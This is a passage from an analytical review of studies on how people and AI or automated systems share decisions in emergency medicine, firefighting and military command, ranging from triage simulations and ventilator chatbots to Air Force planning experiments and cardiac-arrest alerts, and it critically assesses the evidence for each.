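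However, participants who felt in control were not necessarily relying on their own judgment. They took advice that matched their first opinion as confirmation, but many changed their decision when the advice differed, because they assumed that the software reflected what other doctors would do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had chosen care for each patient as if there were no shortage of beds. The software recommended their most popular choice for which a bed was free. Participants felt most in control in the round where they received this advice. The interviews don't show how many decisions changed or whether patients did worse as a result.

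Participants found dynamic task allocation faster than working with advice, and they valued being able to move patients between the lists. But most struggled to keep an overview, because both lists drew on the same beds. While a doctor was considering her own patient, the software could fill the last intensive care bed. Doctors therefore have to keep track of the software's decisions as well as their own, which takes up part of the time that dividing the work was meant to save. Two participants avoided this by relying on the software, and one deliberately left patients on its list so that they would be treated sooner.

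The software could explain its choices by stating how confident it was, which facts about the patient had influenced the choice, or why it had chosen one option over another. Participants rarely read these explanations. One said during the advice round that the text took too long to read, and another said during the autonomous round that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, all the participants called the explanations useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that overtrust may be another reason they went unread. The explanations were supposed to prevent overtrust, but people who already trust the software see little reason to read them. A protocol that depends on explanations therefore has to include time for reading them, or replace the text with something a person can take in at a glance.

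The study was qualitative and based on interviews and what participants said aloud as they worked. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so by the time they reached supervised autonomy they had more practice, were perhaps more tired, and had just used two arrangements that gave them more power. That contrast may explain some of their dislike of supervised autonomy. They rated the realism of the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100, though two thought patients arrived too quickly.

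Van der Waa and colleagues distinguish three things researchers can measure: whether people feel in control, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether its behaviour fits the person's moral values. Their study was mainly about the first. The screen kept a running count of recoveries and deaths, but the researchers did not report which arrangement saved more patients. Supervised autonomy could have saved the most, since no patient had to wait for a person to decide, or the fewest, if the scoring rule sent the wrong people to intensive care.

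### Recommendations that arrive after the decision

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni and colleagues ran a larger experiment that measured whether decisions were correct. They began by asking 19 physicians what a decision support system for treating injured children should show. Seventeen wanted it to recommend treatments, and only three wanted information on how well its model performed. In later interviews, one doctor complained that a label such as "medium risk" would leave him wondering whether the system recommended the treatment.

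The researchers then tested two displays on 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior staff from six American health systems. Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. In each case, a recorded voice took about 90 seconds on average to report the injury, vital signs and examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers had chosen cases in which at least one of the two decisions was close.

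Participants had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the reported facts and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and made three of its 12 recommendations wrong. The order of the three conditions varied between participants, which avoids the main weakness of the pandemic simulation.

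| Support | Correct, if the final answer came during the report | Correct, if it came after the report | Odds of a correct answer compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | |
| Information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Participants were more often right with information and recommendations than with no AI (p = 0.01). Information alone had no clear effect. The odds of being right were 1.44 times as high with recommendations as with information alone, but the interval ran from 0.96 to 2.14, so the experiment can't establish that the recommendations made the difference.

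The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. Participants settled most of their answers while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation had appeared. These early answers were right 64 percent of the time in cases that later showed recommendations and 55 percent in cases with information only, although both displays had shown the same kind of information up to that point. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were counted, because an early mistake no longer counted as an early final answer if the participant corrected it after seeing a recommendation. Chance may also have contributed.

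The recommendations directly changed few answers. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation in 15 of the 408 decisions in that condition, or less than 4 percent, whereas the overall improvement over no AI was about nine percentage points. In 51 other decisions, participants kept a wrong answer although a correct recommendation was on the screen. Some participants may also have listened more carefully because they knew a recommendation was coming, but the experiment did not test this.

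Neither display changed how long the doctors took to give their first or final answer. They were already quick. In about half of decisions, they chose an answer after hearing the ambulance crew's report and the first vital signs in the emergency department, before learning the examination findings. They ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. The doctors shortened the decisions themselves, as people did in the hotel-review experiment.

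#### When the recommendation was wrong

Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.47). However, the comparison includes 134 decisions that the recommendation could not have affected, because participants had moved on before it appeared.

When a recommendation appeared, participants made the right decision in 132 of 203 cases (65 percent) if it was correct and in 36 of 71 (51 percent) if it was wrong. This gap doesn't prove that wrong advice misled them, because the researchers had placed all the wrong recommendations on close decisions, which were harder. After seeing a wrong recommendation, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. In 12 other decisions, they had not answered before the wrong recommendation appeared, and they then got six right and six wrong.

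An early answer therefore seems to have protected doctors against bad advice but also made them less likely to use good advice. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75 percent of the time, more often than they were. The researchers chose that accuracy rate, and a real system might be more or less accurate.

Earlier recommendations could have had more influence, but the software would have had less information to base them on. Mastrianni and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty for emergency care, because information arrives throughout the event. For the bleeding cyclist in the earlier example, an early recommendation could alert the blood bank, and a later one could help the team decide whether to order a transfusion.

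Participants disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation because it made him stop and think, even if it was wrong, while a surgeon found the same experience unsettling. A junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the software in a real emergency, and others worried that a record of ignored advice could count against them in court. These pressures were weaker in an online experiment where each person worked alone. A trauma team would also have to decide what to do when the surgeon follows the software and the emergency physician doesn't.

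### Combat medics with a chatbot

*Conversational AI in tactical combat casualty care* (Páleník, Soták and colleagues, 2025) studied a task with clearer right answers. In ten simulated cases, 42 Czech combat medics adjusted a ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient. They had to set the volume of each breath, the breathing rate, the oxygen concentration, the pressure that keeps the lungs open, and the ratio of breathing in to breathing out. In five of the cases, they had help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had adapted to military treatment guidelines.

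The study's registration sets out a broader aim than the published results cover. Charles University's *Conversational AI in Tactical Casualty Care* describes a plan to test whether the model improved accuracy and speed without compromising the medics' autonomy. The main outcome was accuracy, with 2 points for an excellent setting, 1 for an acceptable one and none for a failure. The other outcomes were decision speed and how useful medics found the help. None of the listed outcomes measured autonomy.

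Páleník and colleagues report that overall performance rose by 79.7 percent with help from the model. The largest improvement was in the volume of each breath (164.2 percent), and the smallest was in the ratio of breathing in to breathing out (19 percent). Their published summary gives no result for speed, so the study doesn't yet support the claim that the model saves time. Medics had to enter blood test results, vital signs and ventilator readings on a handheld device, which in a real emergency could take longer than setting the ventilator from memory.

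The large percentages partly reflect a low starting point. If the published scores use the registered scale, the medics averaged at most 0.76 points out of 2 for breath volume without help, which is worse than "acceptable". A 164.2 percent increase from any higher score would exceed the maximum. The registration also excluded medics with advanced training in critical care or ventilation, and less experienced medics benefited most from the help.

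The correct breath volume depends on the patient's ideal body weight, and Páleník and colleagues attribute the large improvement to the calculation of that weight. A printed table of volumes by height and sex might also have helped, but the study only compared having the chatbot with not having it.

The model's own recommendations scored higher than the medics who used it, just as the aid in the luggage experiments mostly outscored its users. In some cases, then, medics must have changed good advice for the worse, overlooked it or failed to get it from the model. These results do not clearly favour a protocol in which the software sets the ventilator unless the medic objects, because the researchers had adapted the model to the same kind of guidelines that they used for scoring. A medic who departed from a guideline for a good reason would have lost points, and the model would have gained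 them for applying it mechanically. Páleník and colleagues consider the system unready for operational use and call their results exploratory.

### Different roles for different decisions

Researchers chose the machine's role in the triage and trauma simulations, but a Dutch study let firefighters state a preference for each decision. *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming* (Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx, 2021) surveyed 19 firefighters with leading roles in their brigades about software that tracks clouds of toxic gas. An "informing" version displayed the cloud and its predicted path, an "advising" version also recommended actions, and a "deciding" version could act by itself.

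The firefighters worked through a train accident with a chlorine leak and an industrial accident with escaping sulphur dioxide. They used the informing and advising versions first, and then saw how the deciding version would have handled three of the same decisions. For each decision, they could let the deciding version decide or switch back to the informing or advising version.

Fourteen of the 19 would have let the software warn team members inside the danger zone on its own, but the same number preferred that it only advise on alerting the public. Beuker and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect on citizens' safety. A false public alert could also do more harm, because it could disrupt a whole district and make people slower to respond to the next one, whereas a false team warning may send a few firefighters out of an area unnecessarily. On that reasoning, an automatic default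 suits team warnings better than public alerts.

For a third decision, where to measure the gas, the firefighters had no clear common preference. Specialists in hazardous materials, who usually make this decision themselves, tended to give the software less freedom than commanders and policy makers did. They also followed its advice less often overall, 67 percent of the time compared with 87.5 percent. On alerting the public, five of the 11 specialists rejected the advice, but only one of the eight others did. The specialists may have seen weaknesses that the others missed, or they may have trusted their own judgment too much. The acceptance rates can't settle this, because they don't measure whether the advice was right.

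The firefighters correctly answered 87 percent of the questions about the state of the incident, with no difference between the informing and advising versions. But they were filling in an online survey, without the breathing equipment or danger of a real leak. In a thesis on the same survey, *Designing Human-Agent-Teaming for First Responders*, Beuker (2021) describes the simulation as low in fidelity and recommends software that can change its role to suit the person and the decision.

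Such flexibility makes the software harder for colleagues to predict. If one commander lets the software warn the crew and the next one doesn't, a firefighter who hears no warning can't interpret the silence without knowing who is in charge. Work agreements, which record permissions and duties between people and machines, could reduce this problem if the team settles them at the start of an incident. In *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, Leijnse (2021) designed them for a firefighter, a team leader and a software agent dealing with a leak of hazardous material. Each agreement names the party that must do something and the party to which it owes that duty.

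Leijnse's agreements covered whom the software should notify when the weather changes, how to notify them, and whether a robot should take over the firefighter's task. For example, an agreement might require that if the wind starts blowing the gas towards the firefighter, the software must sound an alarm in his headset and inform the team leader. The team leader then knows about the danger even if the firefighter is too busy to respond, and the firefighter knows that the team leader has been told.

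Thirteen firefighters and 11 specialists in human-machine teams contributed to the work. Leijnse concluded that notifications and software behaviour adapted to each user would probably improve team performance significantly. This conclusion is based mainly on what participants expected after seeing the designs. Researchers could test the agreements by comparing how many warnings reach the right person in time with and without them.

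### Software that shares a medic's priorities

The pandemic simulation used four questions to capture a person's priorities. In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), attempts this on a much larger scale. It investigates whether people are more willing to delegate a dangerous decision to software that shares their priorities. *Aligned* software, in this sense, makes the choices a particular person would probably make.

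*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents one way to build and test such software, using a set of triage scenarios. Each describes a situation and offers several choices, which the researchers labelled as high or low on a trait such as risk aversion. They identified the traits from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. A language model receives a target, such as high risk aversion, and has to pick the matching choice. The test measures how well the model follows the target, not whether patients would survive, because the scenarios often have no right answer. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), part of the DARPA programme, applies the idea of alignment outside emergency medicine, to health insurance choices.

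British researchers tried the programme's methods with military personnel in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 statement from Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, the researchers first measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, with many simulated casualties. They asked, for example, whether a participant would treat an injured attacker before a victim, or favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. Other questions concerned patients' life expectancy and quality of life.

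Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic. The medic was software that the researchers had either aligned with the participant's priorities or deliberately misaligned. Participants learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI.

Dstl expects that greater willingness to delegate could allow medics to treat larger groups of casualties sooner, but the trials have not yet confirmed this. The statement does not give the number of participants, delegation rates or treatment times, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way.

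The disguise helps the researchers separate the effect of shared priorities from people's general attitudes to AI, but it also limits what the results can predict. Someone who would trust a human medic with the same priorities might refuse once she knows the medic is software, and in a real protocol she would have to know. Comparing informed and uninformed participants would show how much this knowledge matters.

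Even a clear preference for aligned software would not show that the software makes good decisions. A medic may trust it because it repeats her own mistakes, and it could repeat them for a hundred casualties before anyone noticed. Some of the measured preferences may also be unsuitable for any protocol. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can determine the order in which the wounded are treated, so a medic may not favour soldiers from her own side. Planners have to decide which of a medic's priorities she is entitled to pass on before they let software act on them.

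## Simulations of military command

Command teams divide a decision among several people, so their protocols must cover how members inform each other as well as what the machine may do. The US Navy studied both in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which it began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) contrasts this programme with earlier ones, which tried to give officers more time by processing and displaying data faster. The new programme aimed to improve the decisions themselves through better displays and team training.

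### New displays for two officers

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes displays for officers in a ship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons. Tests in simulated coastal operations had indicated that the systems then in use served even experienced decision makers poorly. The new displays supported both recognition-primed decisions and explanation-based reasoning, in which a person looks for an account of events that fits the evidence. The two complement each other, because an officer who recognises a contact as an attacker can then check whether an attack would explain everything the contact has done.

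Only the captain and the tactical action officer, who leads the team in the centre, received these displays. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that earlier studies had found that the displays and the training each improved performance under stress. They planned to test the two together in 1999 by comparing eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, in four 30-minute scenarios. The full set of training methods would have taken about 12.5 hours, so they cut it to about 5.5. This design tests the displays and training as a package, so it can't identify which part works. Teams with the package also took part for two days instead of one, so any improvement could be partly due to extra time on the task.

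Crews could use the displays to review rules they found hard to follow in time. The rules of engagement required a crew to verify that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before issuing a warning. Near a coast, a hostile aircraft could often fire on the ship from inside that airspace, and inexperienced students often handled such cases badly. After an exercise, the team could replay the scenario, pause at that moment and plan what to do next time. Because crews can't change their rules of engagement, the plan could cover what to prepare while they wait for the aircraft to leave its airspace.

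### Telling before anyone asks

The training was meant to reduce the time teams spend on questions. Team members coordinate explicitly when one asks and another answers, and implicitly when one sends what another will need before being asked. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, of the research company Alphatech, expected effective teams to shift towards implicit coordination as stress rose. To do this, team members need a shared mental model, which is a similar understanding of the situation and each other's tasks.

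Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, measured anticipation as the ratio of how often people passed on information to how often they requested it. For example, a team that passed on information 40 times and made 20 requests would have a ratio of 2. If it learned to pass on the same information after only 10 requests, the ratio would rise to 4, and at five seconds per request the team would save 50 seconds.

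Alphatech tested whether teams could learn to work this way. Twelve five-person teams at two naval schools defended a simulated ship in the Persian Gulf, once under low stress and once under high stress. The researchers raised stress by increasing the workload and making contacts harder to identify. Teams then received one of three treatments and completed two more scenarios.

Four teams received no significant training. Four learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt to them, watched films of good and bad teamwork, and practised in two extra scenarios. The last four received the same training, but each team's tactical action officer also had to report an assessment of the situation every three minutes. The other team members then needed to speak up only when they had information that differed from the report. These reports are a small pre-established protocol, since they fix who speaks,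 when and about what.

Observers scored performance and teamwork from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages that Green calculated.

| Treatment | Performance, before → after | Teamwork, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No significant training | 3.56 → 3.58 | 3.40 → 3.53 |
| Adaptation training | 3.56 → 4.28 | 3.54 → 4.26 |
| Adaptation training and regular reports | 4.69 → 5.52 | 4.56 → 5.42 |

After Green adjusted for starting scores, the treatments differed significantly in performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). But the teams with regular reports had started more than a point ahead of the others, and their performance rose only slightly more than that of teams with adaptation training alone. Green did not test whether training with reports worked better than training alone.

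The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Green's analysis used 24 pairs of scores from only 12 teams, and two scores from the same team are not independent. Each school had different observers, and the measured effect was much larger at one school than at the other. Observers could presumably hear which teams were giving regular reports. The trained teams may also have benefited from their extra practice scenarios, regardless of what they learned about coordination.

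Entin and Serfaty reported that the training helped especially under high stress, and they linked the improvement to a marked shift towards anticipation. Green found no significant effect of stress on either score, and teams with adaptation training alone improved less under high stress than under low stress. Green suggested that no experiment can reproduce the stress of being at sea, where a single unidentified aircraft can worry a crew as much as a crowded screen. However, Sperry analysed the communication data from the same experiment and found that high stress weakened teamwork and communication. The evidence that the training improved teams is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped most under high stress.

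Sperry found that the best teams reported a higher workload than the others, perhaps because predicting what a colleague will need takes effort. Asking fewer questions may therefore not reduce a team's mental workload. The best teams also had more confidence in their tactical action officers.

A leader's regular report can also spread a mistake. Sperry describes an earlier Alphatech experiment in which team members who received the leader's current assessment coordinated less explicitly but made more errors. If the officer reports that a contact is hostile, her team may stop looking for evidence that it isn't, much as people in laboratory experiments anchor on a machine's label. Green recommended training teams to speak up when they disagree with the report. A protocol could make speaking up easier by having the officer end each report with the fact that would most change her mind, so someone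 knows to look for it.

### Who should change the division of work

The Navy's teams changed how their members divided work. Experiments with uncrewed vehicles have examined how people and machines divide work, and who should decide when the division changes.

In 2005 Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Miller and colleagues published experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants could steer the robots through points on a map or call plays. Plays increased the success rate and shortened missions when participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. Participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. In a further experiment, more flexible controls helped people supervising four robots but not those supervising eight. Supervising eight robots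 may have left people too little attention to choose well among the controls.

Kidwell and colleagues compared adaptable and adaptive allocation in 2012, also with a simulation of several uncrewed vehicles. Participants either set the level of automation themselves or worked with software that changed it according to their performance. Setting it themselves increased their workload, but they detected changes better and were more confident in their decisions. This suggests that the choice between the two methods depends partly on whether a crew can handle the extra work.

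De Greef and colleagues reported in 2010 that adaptive allocation made naval command work more efficient in a realistic simulation. The result supports letting the division of work change, but does not establish that software should change it instead of the officer.

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of the two approaches, in which software proposed taking over and the pilot accepted or refused. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, attacking ground targets, refuelling in the air and avoiding missiles. In another arrangement, they could switch on an autopilot themselves.

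| Arrangement | Mission performance | Strikes missed | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Pilot may switch on an autopilot | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| Software proposes to take over | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

Average results were best when the software proposed the handover, but the study's design weakens the comparison. Every pilot flew first without assistance, then with the autopilot and then with the proposals, before repeating the sequence, so practice could account for part of the improvement. Unlike the autopilot, the software could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, and the difference may come from that ability rather than from who suggested the handover.

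The number of strikes also appears to be small. Paul and colleagues present the results as initial data from a pilot study and report only averages. The smallest number of strikes that would produce all three percentages is 24 per arrangement, with 8, 3 and 2 missed. If there were 24, the autopilot and the software's proposals differed by a single strike. Two of the researchers work for Thales, which developed the underlying method of sharing tasks.

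These averages do not separate out the time lost in switching control, which matters for designing a handover rule. Suppose automation saves an operator 12 seconds of work in every minute, but she needs 9 seconds to hand over a task and another 9 to take it back. The handover saves time only if the machine keeps the task for more than 90 seconds. If it keeps the task for just 30 seconds, she loses 12 seconds overall. Paul and colleagues recommend measuring warnings before a transition and how often control switches. Researchers would also need to measure how long people take to understand the situation again after each switch.

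### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested a different use of machines, in which software drafts plans and people choose among them. In 2025 it held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

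In the second, DASH 2, six companies and a military team built software to match targets with available aircraft and weapons. Developers watched crews work without machine help and had two weeks to build their tools. DASH 3 covered broader "courses of action", sequences of steps towards a commander's goal. These included planning a long-range strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. American, British and Canadian personnel took part.

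| | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, time | About 19 minutes | Less than 1 minute |
| DASH 3, plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Published figures for the increase in speed vary widely. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain for DASH 2 by comparing the time per plan. Comparing the time to produce the whole set, 16 minutes against 8 seconds, gives a 120-fold gain. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, Collins (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, called the machines' recommendations 16 times faster. For DASH 3, Ohlund said that the software was up to 90 percent faster, although a fall from 19 minutes to less than one would be about 95 percent or more. These figures may come from different tools or tasks, but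 no published method reconciles them.

The accounts of how good the software's recommendations were in DASH 2 are also hard to reconcile. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that the software was about as accurate as people. It adds that in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, though this higher figure is only a projection. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software assigning a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. Such a plan could look sound to anyone who didn't check both the sensor and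 the forecast.

DASH 3 produced better figures but did not fully test this weakness. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. However, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff instead introduced events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore encouraging for the simulated conditions, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of mismatch that Claude described.

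The comparison with people was also uneven. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately given participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One enlisted participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of instructions and data on weapons, which people sometimes forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reorganised every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use, and the "less than 1 minute" does not include that preparation.

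The 97 percent figure is also for the best tool, while the 48 percent appears to describe human performance in general. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The gap is large enough that the tool may well have won either way. But a commander has to choose a tool before seeing how each one performs on the problem at hand.

The service that ran the experiments made most of these claims, and it hasn't said publicly who judged the plans, how many they judged or what made a plan "viable". Green could question the Navy's results because he had the rating forms and the scores for every run, but outside researchers have no comparable records for DASH. In a summary of "a coalition trial", the Royal Australian Air Force repeats the claim that AI cut planning from minutes to seconds while people stayed in charge. The summary shouldn't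 count as independent confirmation, because it includes no trial name or figures and its wording is close enough to accounts of DASH 3 that it probably describes the same event.

The Air Force held a separate exercise in November 2025 to test tools closer to operational use for replanning missions and targeting. British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand personnel attended, according to DefenseScoop (2025). In July 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported that the Air Force had observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in another experiment.

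### What remains after the plan appears

In DASH 2, people still had to check that plans were viable and decide which to use. This work can take up all the time the software saves. If a staff took two minutes to check each of the software's ten plans, it would need just over 20 minutes in total, compared with 16 minutes to write three plans by hand. Checking all ten saves time only if each check takes less than about 95 seconds. This calculation favours the human planners because it assumes that their plans need no checking, but more than half of the human plans in DASH 3 failed.

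The staff could check only the three plans the software ranks highest, which would take about six minutes. But the ranking would then determine which plans the commander sees. In DASH 2, two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can compare 300 plans under time pressure, so the extra plans help only if the software can pick out the good ones.

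The effect of human checks depends on the software's accuracy and on how carefully reviewers look. If 30 of 100 plans are faulty, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the faults and approve every sound plan, they approve 70 sound plans and 12 faulty ones, so about 15 percent of the approved plans are faulty. If only 3 plans in 100 are faulty, and reviewers trust the software so much that they catch only one fault in ten, less than 3 percent of the approved plans are faulty. An accurate tool could therefore improve decisions even with poor human checks, so it matters a great deal whether the 97 percent figure would hold with real data, bad weather and an enemy who tries to mislead the software.

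A viable plan can still be a poor choice if it uses scarce missiles on a minor target or exposes a tanker aircraft that the commander needs later. To find out whether people decide better with the software, researchers would have to score the plan that people finally chose and compare it with the plans that people and the software each chose alone. DASH 2 compared crews with and without software, but the published figures mostly describe the software's output. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of that output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her description suggests that people did a substantial part of the work after the software had finished, and the published times don't include that work.

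Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 steps took two hours and people spent 19 minutes of that generating courses of action, software that did so instantly would shorten the process by about 16 percent.

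## Trials in emergency care

Researchers can find out whether a protocol keeps people alive by testing it on real patients, but not by simulation. Most trials, however, mainly measure speed or adherence (whether staff follow the protocol). Both can improve without helping anyone if the steps don't suit the patient or the minutes saved are too few to matter. The protocols tested on patients range from on-screen prompts, which leave every decision to the team, to defibrillators, which determine whether a patient may receive a shock.

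### Prompts in the trauma bay

*Challenges to Real-Time Decision Support in Health Care*, by Fitzgerald, Farrow and colleagues, describes a system that doctors and software engineers built at The Alfred, a large trauma hospital in Melbourne. The system shows a team its next steps during the first 30 minutes after a patient arrives. A scribe types findings and treatments into a terminal, and a monitor supplies the vital signs. The software runs this information through decision trees and displays the resulting steps on a 40-inch screen. Staff from emergency medicine, surgery, anaesthesia, radiology and nursing agreed on the trees beforehand. The software takes no action if the team ignores a prompt.

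*Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support* (Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of the system between 2006 and 2008. Only two of the hospital's four trauma bays displayed prompts. Reviewers watched video of each case and counted every departure from the decision trees as an error. The study also included a group of patients whom the team had filmed before the software was introduced.

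| Group | Patients | Errors per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 300 | 2.53 |
| Same period as the prompts, but without them | 436 | 2.30 |
| With prompts | 435 | 2.13 |

The fairest comparison, between patients treated in the same period, shows 7 percent fewer errors with the prompts (p = 0.04), or about one fewer for every six patients. This may understate the prompts' benefit, because staff in the bays without them could have learned the decision trees from the other bays. Compared with the earlier group, the reduction is 16 percent, but that figure includes the effects of anything else that changed at the hospital.

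The share of patients treated without any error rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent (p = 0.049). The 16.0 percent probably refers to the earlier group as well, because it is exactly 48 of 300 patients, and no whole number of patients out of 436 rounds to it. Even with prompts, nearly four in five patients experienced at least one error. The team faced a critical decision every 72 seconds, or about 25 in half an hour, so there were many opportunities for error.

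These results measure adherence, and the reviewers judged the team by the same rules that the screen displayed, so a justified departure counted as an error, as it could in the ventilator study. The evidence about patients is therefore more valuable. Fitzgerald and colleagues report fewer complications from the management of shock (p = 0.03), fewer cases of pneumonia from inhaled stomach contents (p = 0.046) and less use of blood (p < 0.001). Using less blood is an improvement only if the patients who went without it didn't need it. The abstract doesn't give the size of these reductions or any figure for deaths.

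Promoters of the system quote larger numbers. Deakin University claims 21 percent fewer errors of omission, 30 percent fewer transfusions and 26 fewer hours in intensive care in *Providing life-saving decision support to hospital trauma teams*. The TR&R Project, which developed the system, claims on its website that errors in managing shock fell by 26 percent. These figures could be consistent with the trial. If omissions made up a third of all errors, for example, a 21 percent fall in omissions alone would reduce total errors by 7 percent. A reader who saw only the omissions figure would then expect about three times the actual overall reduction. Deakin also calls the study independent, although its lead author, Mark Fitzgerald, directs trauma services at The Alfred and helped develop the system.

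### What an ambulance crew can attend to

The Alfred could give one person the job of typing, but an ambulance crew often has only two people, and both may be treating the patient. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about their work and how AI might fit into it. Nearly every device the clinicians already use needs their eyes and hands, which they also need for the patient. Fifteen worried that AI would add to their workload or interrupt them, and 19 worried that it would be inaccurate.

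The information that starts a protocol is also unreliable. One clinician had repeatedly gone to calls about abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Software that relied on the dispatcher's category would have opened the wrong protocol. Other clinicians worked in areas with poor reception, and one predicted that crews would abandon a tool the first time it lost its connection.

Hou and colleagues recommend spoken output, data taken directly from the monitors, confirmation with a single tap, and core functions that work offline. For the most severe emergencies, they suggest software that collects data without giving prompts the crew must evaluate. This seems to conflict with the Melbourne trial, in which prompts reduced errors in treating severely injured patients. The difference may be that the Melbourne team had a scribe to enter data and a large screen that nobody had to hold.

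The clinicians didn't object to fixed procedures. Several said that they fall back on their training under stress, and some wanted software that tracks completed steps and shows the next one. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation in which highly stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist actions, although their communication and recall got worse. The interviews can't establish whether the proposed designs would work, because participants were discussing imagined software. Nearly half of the participants were basic-level technicians, with an average of 2.4 years' experience.

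### An accurate alert that changed little

Dispatchers have to recognise cardiac arrest from what a caller says, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that they miss up to a quarter of cases. Copenhagen's emergency service tried to help them with software that analysed each call as it happened and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, but if she accepted it, the protocol required her to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

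Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly assigned each call that triggered an alert to have it shown to the dispatcher or suppressed. They analysed the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of arrests with the alert and 90.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began CPR instructions in 65 percent of calls with the alert and 62 percent without it, also not a significant difference.

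Yet across the 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for dispatchers. Several features of the protocol and the trial can explain why this advantage didn't carry over.

Cardiac arrest is rare even among emergency calls, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, as it did with automatic braking. In 10,000 calls, about 66 would concern a cardiac arrest, and the software would detect 56 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 2.6 percent of the other calls, or about 258, so more than four in five alerts would be wrong. Dispatchers who noticed this had good reason to rely on their own judgement, the reverse of automation bias. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software didn't explain its alerts, so dispatchers couldn't easily tell correct alerts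 from false ones.

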